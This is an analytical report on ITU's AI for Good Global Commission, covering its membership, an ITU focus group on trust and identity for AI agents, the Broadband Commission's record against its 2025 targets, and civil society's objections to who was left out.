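| More than $100 billion towards connecting people who are offline, which exceeded the target | The Partner2Connect Digital Coalition |
| A final report on protecting submarine cables, with recommendations | The International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience |

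The skills announcement is linked to the Commission through will.i.am, but he took part as a goodwill ambassador, and ITU does not connect the new partners with the Commission. The cable group, another advisory body, adopted a report at its last meeting that governments and companies can read and judge. That group had been at work since 2024, so the Commission could hardly have produced a comparable report on its first day.

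The focus group is the easiest of these to mistake for a result of the meeting. ITU announced it on 9 July, the day after Commissioners reportedly called for action on trust. The closing release covered the two in consecutive paragraphs and began the second with a reference to trust.

According to ITU (2026), the ITU Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI will address two problems that arise when software acts on people's behalf. An agent may impersonate a person or organisation, or it may take unauthorised actions across several connected systems. ITU wants people to keep meaningful control when agents carry out financial transactions or operate critical infrastructure.

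The group distinguishes identity, meaning who is acting, from trustworthiness, meaning how reliably that actor will behave. If an agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank needs proof of whose agent it is, but that proof does not show whether the agent has misunderstood or exceeded its instructions. A system that checks only identity would let through a properly registered agent that behaves badly.

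Experts in the group are to produce six things:

- common terms and definitions
- reference designs for how agents identify themselves, find one another and work together
- frameworks for judging whether an agent is trustworthy throughout its period of use
- ways for different digital identity systems and credentials to work together
- security criteria and benchmarks for assessing agents continuously
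- a plan for coordinating standards work among the expert communities involved

This is technical preparation for standards, and it is much more concrete than anything in the Commission's published record. The group is open to any interested expert in technology, policy, law or regulation. Its co-chairs, Debora Comparin and Amir Banifatemi, are not Commissioners. ITU scheduled the group's first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and its second for Geneva in January 2027.

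None of the sources found credits the Commission with creating the group, and ITU's announcement does not mention the Commission. The group reports to Study Group 17, ITU's expert group for security standards. By 9 July, the day after the Commission met, ITU had already chosen two co-chairs, written a list of tasks, settled the reporting line and planned two meetings. It is unlikely to have done all this in a day, which also counts against a connection.

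The two bodies share an interest in AI agents, and Bogdan-Martin has a leading role in both ITU and the Commission. Commissioners could later endorse the group's work or encourage their companies and governments to use it. Some may have known about the plan on 8 July and welcomed it, but no published account reports that they discussed it.

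## The organisers' case and the record it rests on

In the launch conversation on 8 July, Kagame, Benioff and Bogdan-Martin argued that AI needs a group in which governments and companies sit together. Kagame added that the Broadband Commission had already shown that such a group can work. Readers can check much of that claim against ITU's own statistics.

### The case for a body without legal powers

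Kagame argued that neither governments nor companies could deliver what the world expects from AI on their own, allAfrica reports. According to KT Press, he said success would depend less on technical breakthroughs than on cooperation, and he urged leaders not to treat AI as another field for geopolitical rivalry. Benioff was concerned about the pace of change. He wanted governments, businesses and researchers to face the hard questions before the technology outran public understanding, and he thought this needed a discussion that went beyond regulation. Bogdan-Martin's main question was how AI could benefit everyone, not only the countries and companies that lead its development.

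In the published accounts, none of the three compares the Commission with a treaty or claims that leaders talk more openly in a body without legal powers. But both points follow fairly naturally from what they said, and they strengthen the case.

If Nigeria wanted a large AI data centre, a cloud company would decide whether to build it, a mobile operator would connect customers to it, and the government would handle permits and electricity. Executives from Amazon and the African operator MTN sit on the Commission, as does a Nigerian minister, so the three could settle the outline of a project in one conversation. A treaty would be of little use for this, because companies are not parties to treaties. It would also be slow. The UN General Assembly took eleven months just to agree on how the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would work, even though neither can bind anyone.

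The lack of legal power could also make members more candid. An executive may be more willing to admit that a product causes problems, or a minister to admit that a policy has failed, in a group that cannot fine or outvote them. Members can try out ideas without worrying that they will end up in a binding text.

But they still have reasons to be careful. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same cloud customers, and a minister who hears about a safety problem at the Commission can act on it at home. The Commission's public documents contain no confidentiality rule. The argument about speed also has limits, because a group that meets once a year is only fast if its members or their staff do most of the work between meetings. Members are also much more likely to agree quickly on a project that benefits everyone than on one that costs some of them money.

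### Benioff's conversation and Kagame's results

At the launch, Benioff said the Commission was "not a regulatory body" and described it as "a conversation", according to KT Press. Paul Kagame seemed to contradict this in his opening remarks to the first meeting, published by his office, when he said that a conversation was not enough and asked for tangible outcomes.

The difference between Benioff and Kagame is smaller than it sounds. Benioff was ruling out legal powers, which Kagame had not asked for. Benioff had also told Axios a week earlier that the members would look for areas where they could act together, so he wanted more than talk. allAfrica reports that Kagame praised cooperation at the launch but thought the "delivery process" would decide whether the Commission succeeded.

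The two aims are compatible when members can carry out a promise themselves. Kagame can direct Rwandan ministries, and Benioff can commit Salesforce's money and software. Neither needs a regulator for that. The Commission's plan to pair its calls to action with concrete initiatives would suit such promises.

Candid discussion needs some privacy, but outsiders can only judge whether promises are kept if they know who promised what and by when. The Commission could keep its discussions private but publish the commitments and report on them every year.

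The aims conflict outright when an outcome would hurt a member's business. If Commissioners agreed that companies should test a type of product for longer before releasing it, a company that ignored the agreement would face no penalty and might gain customers from those that complied. A tangible outcome would probably require a regulator, and Benioff said the Commission is not one. Kagame's standard is therefore realistic for much of the Commission's work on access to AI, but much less so for its work on trust.

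### How the Broadband Commission worked

ITU, UNESCO, Kagame and the Mexican telecoms businessman Carlos Slim Helú founded the Broadband Commission in 2010 to make fast internet access a higher priority in international policy. It relied on advocacy, as the new Commission will. More than 170 people served on it, according to its home page.

ITU and UNESCO's *State of Broadband Advocacy Targets* (2025) lists 47 members, including the co-chairs and vice-chairs. At least 16 came from network operators, satellite companies and equipment makers. Others included the prime minister of Barbados, the heads of the World Health Organization and UNICEF, telecoms regulators and two university academics. Six of the 47 are now on the AI for Good Global Commission: Kagame, Bogdan-Martin and the heads of Bharti, MTN, Orange and ZTE.

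The Broadband Commission did its work in three main ways:

- **Working groups.** There were 36, each on a particular problem. One of the later groups, on small businesses, had GSMA and the International Trade Centre as co-chairs and published a report on what keeps such firms offline.
- **An annual report.** *The State of Broadband* appeared in 15 editions, which contained more than 70 policy recommendations.
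- **Numbered targets.** Each had a deadline, and most had a figure that outsiders could check against statistics.

ITU and UNESCO describe the June 2025 edition of the annual report as a collaboration that drew on contributions from the members and their organisations, so it was not an independent review. In it, the operator Vodacom describes its own discount packages as very good value, and the chief technology officer of the equipment maker Ericsson argues against broad regulation of AI. If the new Commission produces its reports in the same way, companies that sell AI could contribute to its assessments of AI.

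The Broadband Commission's targets expired at the end of 2025, and it published a closing message on 20 February 2026. Paul Kagame had expected the commission to continue. In a speech for its fifteenth anniversary, published on his website, he said that the next phase had to "accelerate and finish what we have started". He said affordability, skills, local content and the gap between women and men needed as much urgency as infrastructure. Less than five months after the closing message, ITU announced the AI commission with Kagame as co-chair.

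### The seven targets for 2025

The Broadband Commission set seven targets in 2018 and called them "ambitious but achievable", according to ITU's *The affordability of ICT services 2024*. In June of the deadline year, ITU and UNESCO concluded that the targets "have not yet been achieved". Later ITU statistics make it clearer whether some of them were met.

| Target for 2025 | Latest figures | Met on time? |
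|---|---|---|
| 1. Every country has a funded broadband plan or an equivalent policy | 167 countries had a plan or similar document in 2024 | No |
| 2. Entry-level broadband costs less than 2% of average income in developing countries | About four in ten low- and middle-income economies met this for mobile or fixed service in 2025 | No |
| 3. Internet use reaches 75% worldwide, 65% in low- and middle-income countries and 35% in the least developed countries | 74%, roughly 70% (an estimate explained below) and 34% in 2025; 76% worldwide in 2026 | Partly |
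| 4. 60% of young people and adults have basic digital skills | Data from at most 39 countries for any one skill | Unknown |
| 5. 40% of the world's population uses digital financial services | 64% of people aged 15 and over in 2021 | Yes |
| 6. The share of small businesses without a connection halves from its 2018 level | No global figure | Unknown |
| 7. Women and men are equal on all the other targets | Women's rate of internet use was 94% of men's in 2026 | No |

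The number of countries with a national broadband plan fell from 170 in 2022 to 167 in 2024, mostly because old plans expired. The decline may not mean much, because an earlier Broadband Commission document gave the 2022 figure as 155, and the count seems to depend on what qualifies as a plan. It also includes any strategic document that emphasises broadband, funded or not, although the target was for funded plans. Many governments now cover broadband in wider digital or AI strategies, so the lack of a separate broadband plan is less of a failure than it would have been in 2018.

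**Internet use.** The worldwide goal was 75%. ITU (2026) puts the figure at 74% for 2025 and 76% for 2026, so the world met the goal about a year late. ITU's *Facts and Figures 2025* (2025) puts the 2025 figure for the least developed countries, a UN category of the poorest and most vulnerable states, at 34%, against a goal of 35%.

Low- and middle-income countries probably met their goal of having 65% of people online, although the June 2025 report gives a figure of 54% for them in 2024. That figure is almost certainly for *lower*-middle-income countries alone. High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people. If 93% of those people were online and 54% of everyone else, the world total would have been about 60%, but ITU put it at 68%. The same arithmetic for 2025, using the 94% for high-income countries in ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), gives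 about 70% for low- and middle-income countries.

All of these figures are estimates, so a one-point miss is too small to support a firm conclusion. A year later, ITU raised its 2025 figure for people online by 100 million. Its figure for low-income countries rose from 23% in the 2025 edition to 32% in the 2026 edition, probably in large part because of new data or methods.

**Skills and small businesses.** Nobody can say whether the world met these two targets. ITU and UNESCO had data on digital skills from at most 39 countries, and data on online safety from only 22. Detailed surveys are expensive, so most take place in richer countries. People also misjudge their own abilities, and online surveys leave out those who cannot get online.

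The small-business target was to halve the share of firms without a connection in each sector between 2018 and 2025. In the European Union, 94% of firms with at least ten workers had fixed broadband in 2023. In a survey of 3,325 very small firms in seven African countries, only about 7% used the internet for business, ranging from 24% in South Africa to 1% in Rwanda. Most poorer countries have no regular figures, so these surveys can't be combined into a world total or used to measure change since 2018.

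**Digital finance** is the clearest success. In a World Bank survey, 64% of people aged 15 and over had made or received a digital payment in 2021. Even if no child under 15 did so, that is nearly half the world's population, well above the goal of 40%. According to the June 2025 report, the world passed this target but did not achieve the targets as a group. Many poorer countries were below 40%, and the survey data were already four years old at the deadline.

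Worldwide, 79% of men and 74% of women used the internet in 2026, according to ITU. Women's rate of use was therefore about 94% of men's, up from 90% in 2019. In the least developed countries the gap widened. Women's rate there was 74% of men's in 2019 and 70% in 2024.

### The price target worked through

The price target is the best example of what the Broadband Commission could measure. Its earlier goal was for basic broadband to cost less than 5% of average income, and the 2025 targets cut this to 2%, as the British news site ISPreview reported. The calculation is simple:

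share of income = monthly price of a basic package ÷ monthly gross national income per person × 100

Gross national income is the total income of a country's residents and businesses. If it comes to $1,200 per person per year, that is $100 a month, so a basic package has to cost less than $2 a month to meet the target.

Many countries are far from the target. According to ITU, the median price of mobile broadband in the least developed countries was 6.1% of average income in 2026. In the example, that would be $6.10 a month. To meet the target, the price would have to fall by about two-thirds or average income would have to triple.

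In the deadline year, 130 of the 205 economies with data met the 2% target for mobile broadband and 88 of 195 met it for fixed broadband, according to ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025). Those totals include rich countries, which can meet it easily, but the target was meant for developing countries. Only 54 low- and middle-income economies, roughly four in ten, met it for at least one type of service.

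ITU has also described the mobile target as achieved "at the global level". This is true of the global median, which was 1.4% in 2025 and fell to 1.2% in 2026, but half of all economies can still be far above the median. In 2025, subscribers in low-income economies spent about 22 times as large a share of their income on mobile broadband as those in high-income economies. Landlocked developing countries and small island states met the target as groups for the first time in 2026, after the deadline, though three in ten economies worldwide still met it for neither service.

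The count is hard to follow over time because ITU changed its method for pricing the packages in 2025. The June 2025 report has 65 low- and middle-income economies meeting the target in 2024, compared with 54 in ITU's figures for 2025, but this doesn't mean that broadband became unaffordable in 11 countries.

Average income also hides differences within a country. ITU found that mobile broadband takes a much larger share of income from the poorest 40% than from people on an average income. If a package costs 2% of the average income, someone who earns half the average pays 4% of theirs. The calculation also leaves out the price of a phone. ITU and UNESCO cite a 2020 survey of 70 countries by the Alliance for Affordable Internet. It found that nearly 2.5 billion people lived in countries where the cheapest smartphone cost at least a quarter of the average monthly income, and that in Sierra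 Leone it cost six months' income.

The share can also fall without any change in price. If a package stays at $2.40 while average monthly income rises from $100 to $125, its cost drops from 2.4% to 1.9% of income, and the country meets the target without any action by the operator, the regulator or the Broadband Commission.

### How much credit the Broadband Commission deserves

Kagame said at the launch that the Broadband Commission "actually delivered results", in the sense that connectivity had risen on every continent. The share of the world's people who were online did rise, from about 53% in 2019 to 74% in 2025. But this does not show that the Broadband Commission caused the increase, and internet use was already growing quickly before 2010.

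In his anniversary speech, Kagame told the members that "together, we have lowered the cost of access". Some of them could fairly take credit, since they ran the companies that built the networks and set the prices. They would have done much of that without a commission, because wider coverage and cheaper packages brought in customers. In the foreword to its price report, ITU (2025) credits governments, regulators and industry with the gains in affordability.

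ITU (2025) also found that internet use is highest in economies that meet the 2% target. Low prices probably bring people online, but richer countries tend to have both affordable broadband and other advantages that raise internet use, such as better electricity supply and education. The correlation therefore can't show how much the target itself contributed.

The seven results allow a rough test of the Broadband Commission's influence. An advocacy body should affect government policy most directly, so its influence should be easiest to see in national plans. Yet the number of countries with a plan rose only slightly after 2018, from the 159 ISPreview reported around the time of the new targets to the 167 ITU and UNESCO counted in 2024. The larger gains were in internet use, which depends heavily on companies' investment and rising incomes. This suggests that markets and national policy caused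 most of the gains. The test is not conclusive, because most countries already had a plan by 2018 and the Broadband Commission may have encouraged many of them to write one in its first eight years.

Some of the Broadband Commission's work continues in narrower areas. Its closing message lists projects that the work still informs, including EQUALS, a partnership to close the digital gap between women and men, and Giga, a project of ITU and UNICEF to connect schools. The 2% target also remains in use. ITU used it to compare countries in November 2026, and a government or campaigner can use it to show that local prices are too high. The target is useful, though nobody has quantified its effect.

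ITU and UNESCO, which created the Broadband Commission, also wrote the 2025 assessment of its targets. They are fairly candid about the failures, which makes the assessment more credible, but they measure progress towards the targets and do not try to separate the Broadband Commission's effect from other causes. To do that, an independent evaluator would need to find governments that changed a policy because of the Broadband Commission's recommendations and compare their results with those of similar countries that did not. On the evidence above, the Broadband Commission probably helped a little, but the record does not support crediting it with a large share of the growth in connectivity.

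### From broadband to AI

The AI for Good Global Commission's About Us page describes the Broadband Commission as part of its "proven foundations". Benioff told the launch audience that he hoped for a similar impact. The comparison fits some parts of the new Commission's work better than others.

It holds best for access. Like broadband, AI needs expensive infrastructure that companies mostly own and that governments can help or hinder through permits, taxes and electricity supply. Companies gain customers when more people can use their products, so their interests roughly match the public goal. Axios also thought the Commission might have the most success bringing AI to people without internet access, which is largely the Broadband Commission's unfinished work.

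The old price formula would work for AI with little change. A subscription at $20 a month would cost 20% of average income in a country where that income is $100 a month. The Commission could set a ceiling, count the countries where the price is below it and publish the result every year. It would have to allow for free services and differences in quality, but ITU had to make similar choices when it decided what a basic broadband package contains.

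The Broadband Commission's experience is more of a warning for AI skills, because digital skills were one of the two areas in which it set a target that nobody could measure. AI skills will probably be harder to measure, since the tools change quickly and people agree less on what a competent user should be able to do.

The comparison is weakest on trust. Almost every government and company shared the Broadband Commission's initial goal of getting more people online at a lower price. They could disagree about how to pay for it and still agree on what counted as success. There is no such agreement on AI, where governments differ over how much regulation is needed and what it is for. A measure of safety would be more useful than a survey of public trust, but companies might oppose one that made their products look bad.

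The number of users is also a poorer measure of success for AI than for broadband. Even with broadband, wider use brought harms that the main targets did not capture. The June 2025 report cites a British survey by Lloyds Bank in which people with the strongest digital skills were more than 11 times as likely to have been scammed as those with the weakest, probably because they spent more time online. AI's possible harms include mistaken medical advice and job losses, and the people affected would count as successes under a target for the number of users.

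The Broadband Commission's timetable does not suit AI well either. It could keep the same targets for seven years, from 2018 to 2025, because broadband remained recognisably the same kind of service. A seven-year target for AI could be out of date within a year or two. But if the new Commission revised its targets too often, nobody could tell whether the members had met them.

Outsiders can now say where the Broadband Commission fell short because it set targets. The new Commission has no numbered targets yet, but it could adopt similar ones for access at its next meeting, perhaps with a shorter deadline.

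## The objection that civil society is missing

On 9 July 2026, the day after the first meeting, campaigners and academics published an open letter to Bogdan-Martin about who was missing from the Commission. Over 45 organisations and experts signed it, according to *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), one of the signatories. The signatories wanted strong representation for academia and for civil society, meaning organisations independent of governments and businesses.

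### What the letter asks for

The full text, ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), lists 37 organisations and 11 individuals. One group seems to appear twice, as "Amaranta" and "ONG Amaranta Chile", so the real total is probably 47. The organisations include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights. More than half operate from Africa, Asia, the Middle East or Latin America, the regions the Commission most wants to help. The individuals include David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, and Sonia Livingstone, an expert on child safety at the London School of Economics.

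The letter makes four requests of ITU:

- let independent civil society groups and academics take part "within the Commission itself"
- set up permanent channels through which civil society can inform the Commission's work
- explain how the Commission relates to the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and other UN projects on AI
- meet the signatories, many of whom were in Geneva that week

The first request seems to be for seats, though the letter doesn't use that word, give a number or propose candidates. The letter welcomes the Commission and calls governments and industry "indispensable". It doesn't ask ITU to remove any company or to publish rules on conflicts of interest.

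Giulio Coppi of Access Now, a digital rights group that did not sign the letter, was less patient. He said in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that people at the Summit had spent the week hearing what industry means by "good". Access Now planned a rival event, "Not AI for Good", for the following week.

The request to explain the Commission's role repeats an older complaint about the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) called it unclear how governments and others would use the two bodies' work, and warned that poor coordination could fragment AI governance further. The General Assembly has since settled some of this for the Panel and the Dialogue. The same question now applies to the Commission, which says only that it will "complement" them.

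### Why the signatories think it matters

The letter begins with ITU's own history, citing the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005 that endorsed the idea that governments and companies could not manage the internet alone. ITU has promoted this multistakeholder approach ever since, so the signatories find the Commission's membership "difficult to reconcile" with it. Bogdan-Martin, who leads ITU, still used the same language on the morning of the first meeting, when she told the Summit that "no single stakeholder can shape the future of AI alone".

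That makes the membership look inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the Commission will do worse work. The practical argument is about who suffers when AI goes wrong and who finds out.

Many of those people do not build, buy or write policy on AI. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the Scientific Panel's preliminary report presented evidence of human rights violations and of increased harm to women and children. No Commissioner represents a women's or children's rights organisation.

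Companies and governments can also miss such harms. In the same speech, Bogdan-Martin imagined two pregnant women asking a chatbot about swollen legs. The one who asks in English would probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication, while the one who asks in Kiswahili might hear that there is nothing to worry about. She wouldn't know the answer was wrong, so she would have no reason to complain, and the company's average accuracy could still look excellent. If she died, a health ministry might record the death without learning about the chatbot. A local group that works with expectant mothers has a better chance of connecting her death to the chatbot's answer.

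Livingstone told Stokel-Walker that groups that work with vulnerable people are "quickest to hear the voices" of those whom AI affects. Bogdan-Martin told her story to praise an engineer in Lagos who built a speech recognition system for Kiswahili. Engineers can fix this kind of problem, but someone has to tell them about it first.

Sometimes the government itself causes the harm. One problem Munga wants the Commission to address is states using AI to track down their critics. A state that does this will not volunteer the information, and the company that sold it the software has little reason to. But the Committee to Protect Journalists might hear about it from a reporter who was followed.

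The signatories conclude from this that AI governance without civil society becomes "less trusted, less accountable, and ultimately less effective". People who suspect a body speaks for AI companies will distrust its assurances about AI. Including an organisation that sells nothing and often criticises the industry would make those assurances more believable. It could also improve accountability, because a member that took no part in making a promise is freer to ask whether the others have kept it.

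All of this is plausible, but the letter cites no commission that achieved more because it included civil society. The Broadband Commission had two university academics among its members in 2025 and still missed several of its targets. One or two seats for civil society could also make the Commission look more balanced without changing what it does. The signatories seem aware of this risk, since they also ask for permanent channels and want a part in setting priorities "from the outset". The Commission had its three focus areas by 30 June, so it is too late for them to be involved from the outset.

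Those areas might have been different with civil society involved. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* on the Global Dialogue, civil society groups asked governments to build human rights expertise as well as technical skills, and to make serious commitments on AI's environmental impact. The Commission's three areas include neither human rights nor the environment, although Bogdan-Martin warned the Summit that AI's electricity use was on track to more than double by 2030.

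### Who on the list might count

Published descriptions disagree on whether the Commission's members include civil society. Umunota says the 44 members come from groups that include academia and civil society. KT Press writes that the Commission seeks to bring in civil society, and allAfrica gives this as one of ITU's reasons for creating it. But allAfrica's description of the members mentions only heads of state, chief executives, senior UN officials and leaders of international organisations.

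The Rwandan outlets may have relied on the Commission's web page, *About the Commission*. ITU removed mention of civil society from that page between 30 June and August, perhaps because of the letter or perhaps to correct a mistake. The newer version describes the members more accurately, though the Commission still calls itself "multistakeholder" there.

The list of founding members published by ITEdgeNews is better evidence than any of these descriptions. Only a few of the members listed could plausibly count as civil society.

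| Member | Listed role | Civil society? |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Salobir | President of the Human Technology Foundation and "Expert to the Holy See" | Yes. He leads a foundation, not a company or a public body |
| Jesper Brodin | Chair of The B Team and senior adviser to the IKEA Foundation | Borderline. Neither sells anything, but The B Team is a group of business leaders |
| Vivek Badrinath | Director-General of GSMA | No. GSMA represents mobile operators |
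| Jack Clark | Co-founder and Head of Public Benefit at Anthropic | No. His title suggests a public role, but his employer sells AI |
| Alexander De Croo and Khaled El-Enany | Heads of the UN Development Programme and UNESCO | No. Both work for the public interest, but they answer to governments |

Civil society therefore has one member, or two on a generous reading, and academia has none. Some Commissioners may teach or hold honorary posts, but ITU did not list anyone as an academic.

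The letter's main claim is accurate, both where it describes an "apparent absence of meaningful" representation and where it later refers to civil society's "limited presence". Stokel-Walker overstates slightly in calling civil society voices "missing", since Salobir is there. But one priest who runs a technology foundation can't be expected to cover children's rights, labour, privacy and the environment, all of which the letter mentions.

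Benioff, however, told Axios that the Commission would include people who "represent communities". The presidents and ministers could reasonably say that they do, and an elected government has a stronger claim to speak for its people than an unelected campaign group. But the Commission has members from only eight governments, and governments are unreliable sources on the harms they cause.

### Companies advising on their own industry

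A related complaint is that companies will have too much influence over the rules they have to follow. *La Comisión para la IA de la ONU nace con amplia mayoría* (2026), a short item on the Spanish activist site Insurgente, counts 27 of the 44 members as coming from companies and investment funds, which matches the founding list. It adds that various organisations fear large technology firms will control future regulation, but it doesn't name those organisations.

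The Commission cannot make rules, so "control" is too strong a word. The more realistic danger is that its advice will be slanted. If its work on trust led it to recommend strict regulation, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all bear costs. Its aim under AI Access is more AI infrastructure, which would mean more sales for Nvidia. The advice could still be right, but a minister in a small country would find it hard to tell whether evidence or commercial interest had shaped it.

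The company members don't all want the same things. FedEx and Pfizer are likely to be AI customers, so they could well favour lower prices and more testing. That gives the business group some balance, but only on questions where customers' interests match the public's.

Critics made similar complaints about the Summit before the Commission existed. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, found that 37 of the 82 main-stage speakers in 2025 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. Companies supplied 45% of those speakers, compared with 61% of the Commission's founding members. Birhane told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that a "corporate agenda" had completely overtaken the event.

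Birhane also had a dispute with the organisers over her own keynote. By her account, they approached her two hours beforehand and had her remove references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel from her slides. When she refused to remove a slide reading "No AI for War Crimes", they told her to withdraw, but reversed that decision about ten minutes later. This is only her account, and it concerns a speech rather than a private meeting. It is still relevant because ITU also runs the Commission's secretariat, and a seat on the Commission would be less useful to a critic who couldn't speak freely.

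Nur Laiq, quoted in the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *ReGroup*, thinks the UN should work with technology companies but needs "strict transparency and conflict-of-interest rules". Without them, Laiq warns, cooperation could become "institutional capture", in which companies steer the institution. Laiq was discussing the UN in general, but the advice applies to the Commission too.

The Commission has not published rules on conflicts of interest, funding or the selection of members. Requiring Commissioners to declare their financial interests would take little effort, and members of the Scientific Panel already have to do so. A rule that Commissioners leave the room whenever a subject affects their business would be harder to apply. Nvidia's chief executive, for example, would have to miss most discussions of AI infrastructure, the subject ITU presumably invited him to discuss.

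Money from outside ITU's regular budget is a weaker reason to suspect capture of the organisation as a whole. Governments, the European Commission and other international bodies gave roughly three-quarters of the CHF 24.5 million or so in such contributions that ITU (2026) breaks down by donor type for 2025. Sector Members, a category that includes many companies, gave 17%, and academic institutions gave 0.3%. These figures don't show who pays for the Commission, so ITU would need to publish the Commission's budget separately to show this.

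ITU has helped to choose another body's members more openly. It worked with the African Union Commission and Smart Africa, an alliance for digital development, to select the 15 members of the Africa AI Council. Their call for nominations drew more than 400 applications from people of 57 nationalities, including academics and members of civil society, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council*. ITU could use an open call to fill a few seats for academics and civil society, and keep inviting presidents and chief executives directly, since they are unlikely to answer a call.

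### The case for leaving the membership as it is

The Commission partly answers the critics on its home page, where it says that new Commissioners "are set to join" and will broaden the range of "stakeholder perspectives". There is a precedent in the Broadband Commission, which already had more than 50 members when ITU announced new ones. It later welcomed others, including Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley.

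But the promise gives no number, date or selection method, and it doesn't mention civil society, so ITU could keep it by adding more executives and ministers. The promise probably isn't a response to the letter, since ITU had already written it by 9 July, the day ECNL published the letter.

A second defence, which ITU does not seem to have made publicly, is that leaders' forums have to be small. But the Commission has 44 members, more than the 39 on the UN Secretary-General's earlier advisory body on AI, which included academics and civil society representatives as well as people from governments and technology companies, according to an article by its rapporteurs in Philstar (2024).

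Seniority is a better argument than size for leaving out civil society. A campaign group can't build a data centre or change a tax law, and executives may speak less openly with a critic in the room. If the Commission existed only to arrange joint projects, ITU could reasonably limit it to people who can commit money or change policy. But the Commission also plans to study the risks of AI, so it needs people who know about the harms, whether or not they can do either.

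ITU could also point out that civil society can speak elsewhere, including at the Global Dialogue. The letter thanks the Dialogue's co-chairs and ITU for including civil society there. But the groups had to press for a proper role even in that forum. CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue* reports that Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the Global Network Initiative were among those that wrote to the co-chairs during the preparations. Points made at the Dialogue also have no formal route to the Commission.

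### No public reply so far

ITU published its closing release for the week on 10 July, one day after the letter. The release covers the first meeting but doesn't mention the letter or any new members. General web and news searches found no later reply from ITU and no announcement of a 45th Commissioner. ITU may have answered privately, met some of the signatories in Geneva, or added members without announcing them.

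The signatories wrote to Bogdan-Martin, who has since won a second term, so the decision probably still rests largely with her. She could meet some of the requests without appointing anyone. ITU could publish a page explaining how the Commission fits with the Panel and the Dialogue, and invite public comments on each call to action before Commissioners approve it.

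## Whether the Commission can change what governments and companies do

Even with better-balanced membership, the Commission would rely on governments and companies to act on its advice. A week before the first meeting, Axios doubted that they would. It expected the group to struggle to set concrete goals that could rise above politics and "calls for digital sovereignty", meaning governments' wish to control their own data, infrastructure and technology. It also thought an aim such as "responsible AI solutions" might be welcomed in Geneva but be harder to apply inside individual companies, or in countries whose laws are becoming less alike. It thought the Commission might have the most success with internet access.

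### From a shared aim to a changed practice

If Commissioners agreed on longer testing before release, each member from a company would have to persuade colleagues there to accept the cost and delay. Even a chief executive would find that difficult, and some of these members are not chief executives.

The promise would change very little in a country where the law already required longer tests. A company that also operated in a country without that requirement could quietly drop the promise there while still following the law in the first.

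Senior UN figures were almost as pessimistic about global rules. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the Summit that agreement among the UN's 193 member states was "almost impossible", Stokel-Walker reports. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, said binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Instead, he saw "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that apply to a product's users wherever they live.

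Lamanauskas's remark supports the sceptics on treaties, but it also gives the Commission a reason to exist. If a company's policies apply wherever its products are used, a change at Microsoft or Google could affect more people than a new law would in most countries. Each company has a Commissioner, and neither needs a treaty to change its policies. It is unclear whether a yearly meeting would persuade either company to make a change it would not otherwise have made.

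### What governments wanted in 2026

The American position is the furthest from global regulation. On 19 November, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He spoke four months after the Global Dialogue, and general searches found no American statement from the Dialogue itself.

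The European Union argued nearly the opposite in Geneva. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), an account by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), quotes an EU warning about a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical advances at any cost. The EU applies the same risk-based rules across its single market and says they intervene only where the risk is too high. It bases its approach on human rights law. It also sees safeguards as good for business, because people will not adopt AI they do not trust.

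China's representative, Jia Guide, said on the Summit's opening day that China wants international standards and a stronger role for the UN (Richardson 2026, *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland*, G20 Interfaith Forum). Stokel-Walker reports that a state-backed Chinese academy is already leading an ITU-linked effort to build a testing system for AI models, and that Chinese experts lead a new ITU group on embodied AI, which covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

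Developing countries put more weight on resources. Shaza Fatima Khawaja of Pakistan pointed to lasting imbalances in talent, data and access to computing power, and asked for a global plan to put AI governance into practice. Zambia's representative listed six measures, including access to data, responsible technology transfer, training centres, financing and a say in governance. Kenyan officials said that Africa had not fully embraced AI in healthcare because it still lacked the infrastructure. Richardson heard these requests at the Summit, not at the Dialogue, but the Commission's work on AI Access is supposed to answer requests like these.

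| Government | Position in 2026 | Seat on the Commission? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against "any form of robust regulation" | No, but 12 leaders of American companies are members |
| China | International standards and a stronger UN role | No, but the head of ZTE is a member |
| European Union | Risk-based rules grounded in human rights | No EU official, but the president of Estonia, a member state, belongs |
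| Russia | AI that respects national sovereignty | No |
| Pakistan | Fairer access to talent, data and computing power | No |
| Zambia | Data, technology transfer, finance and representation | No, but the African Union has a seat |
| Kazakhstan | Its own complete set of AI technology, built with regional partners | Yes, Zhaslan Madiyev |

Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo also have seats, so the Commission includes governments with needs like Zambia's. Kazakhstan's plans complicate the hope that the group can rise above digital sovereignty. Madiyev told the Summit that his country wanted to build a "full AI stack", meaning every layer from computing hardware to applications. He planned to cooperate with neighbours, including China, but the goal is still to depend less on other countries' technology.

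The Commission could find it easier to agree on a text about regulation with the United States, China and the European Union absent. But the text would matter less, because those three governments have the most influence over AI companies. The sceptics are therefore probably right that the Commission will not narrow the gap on regulation.

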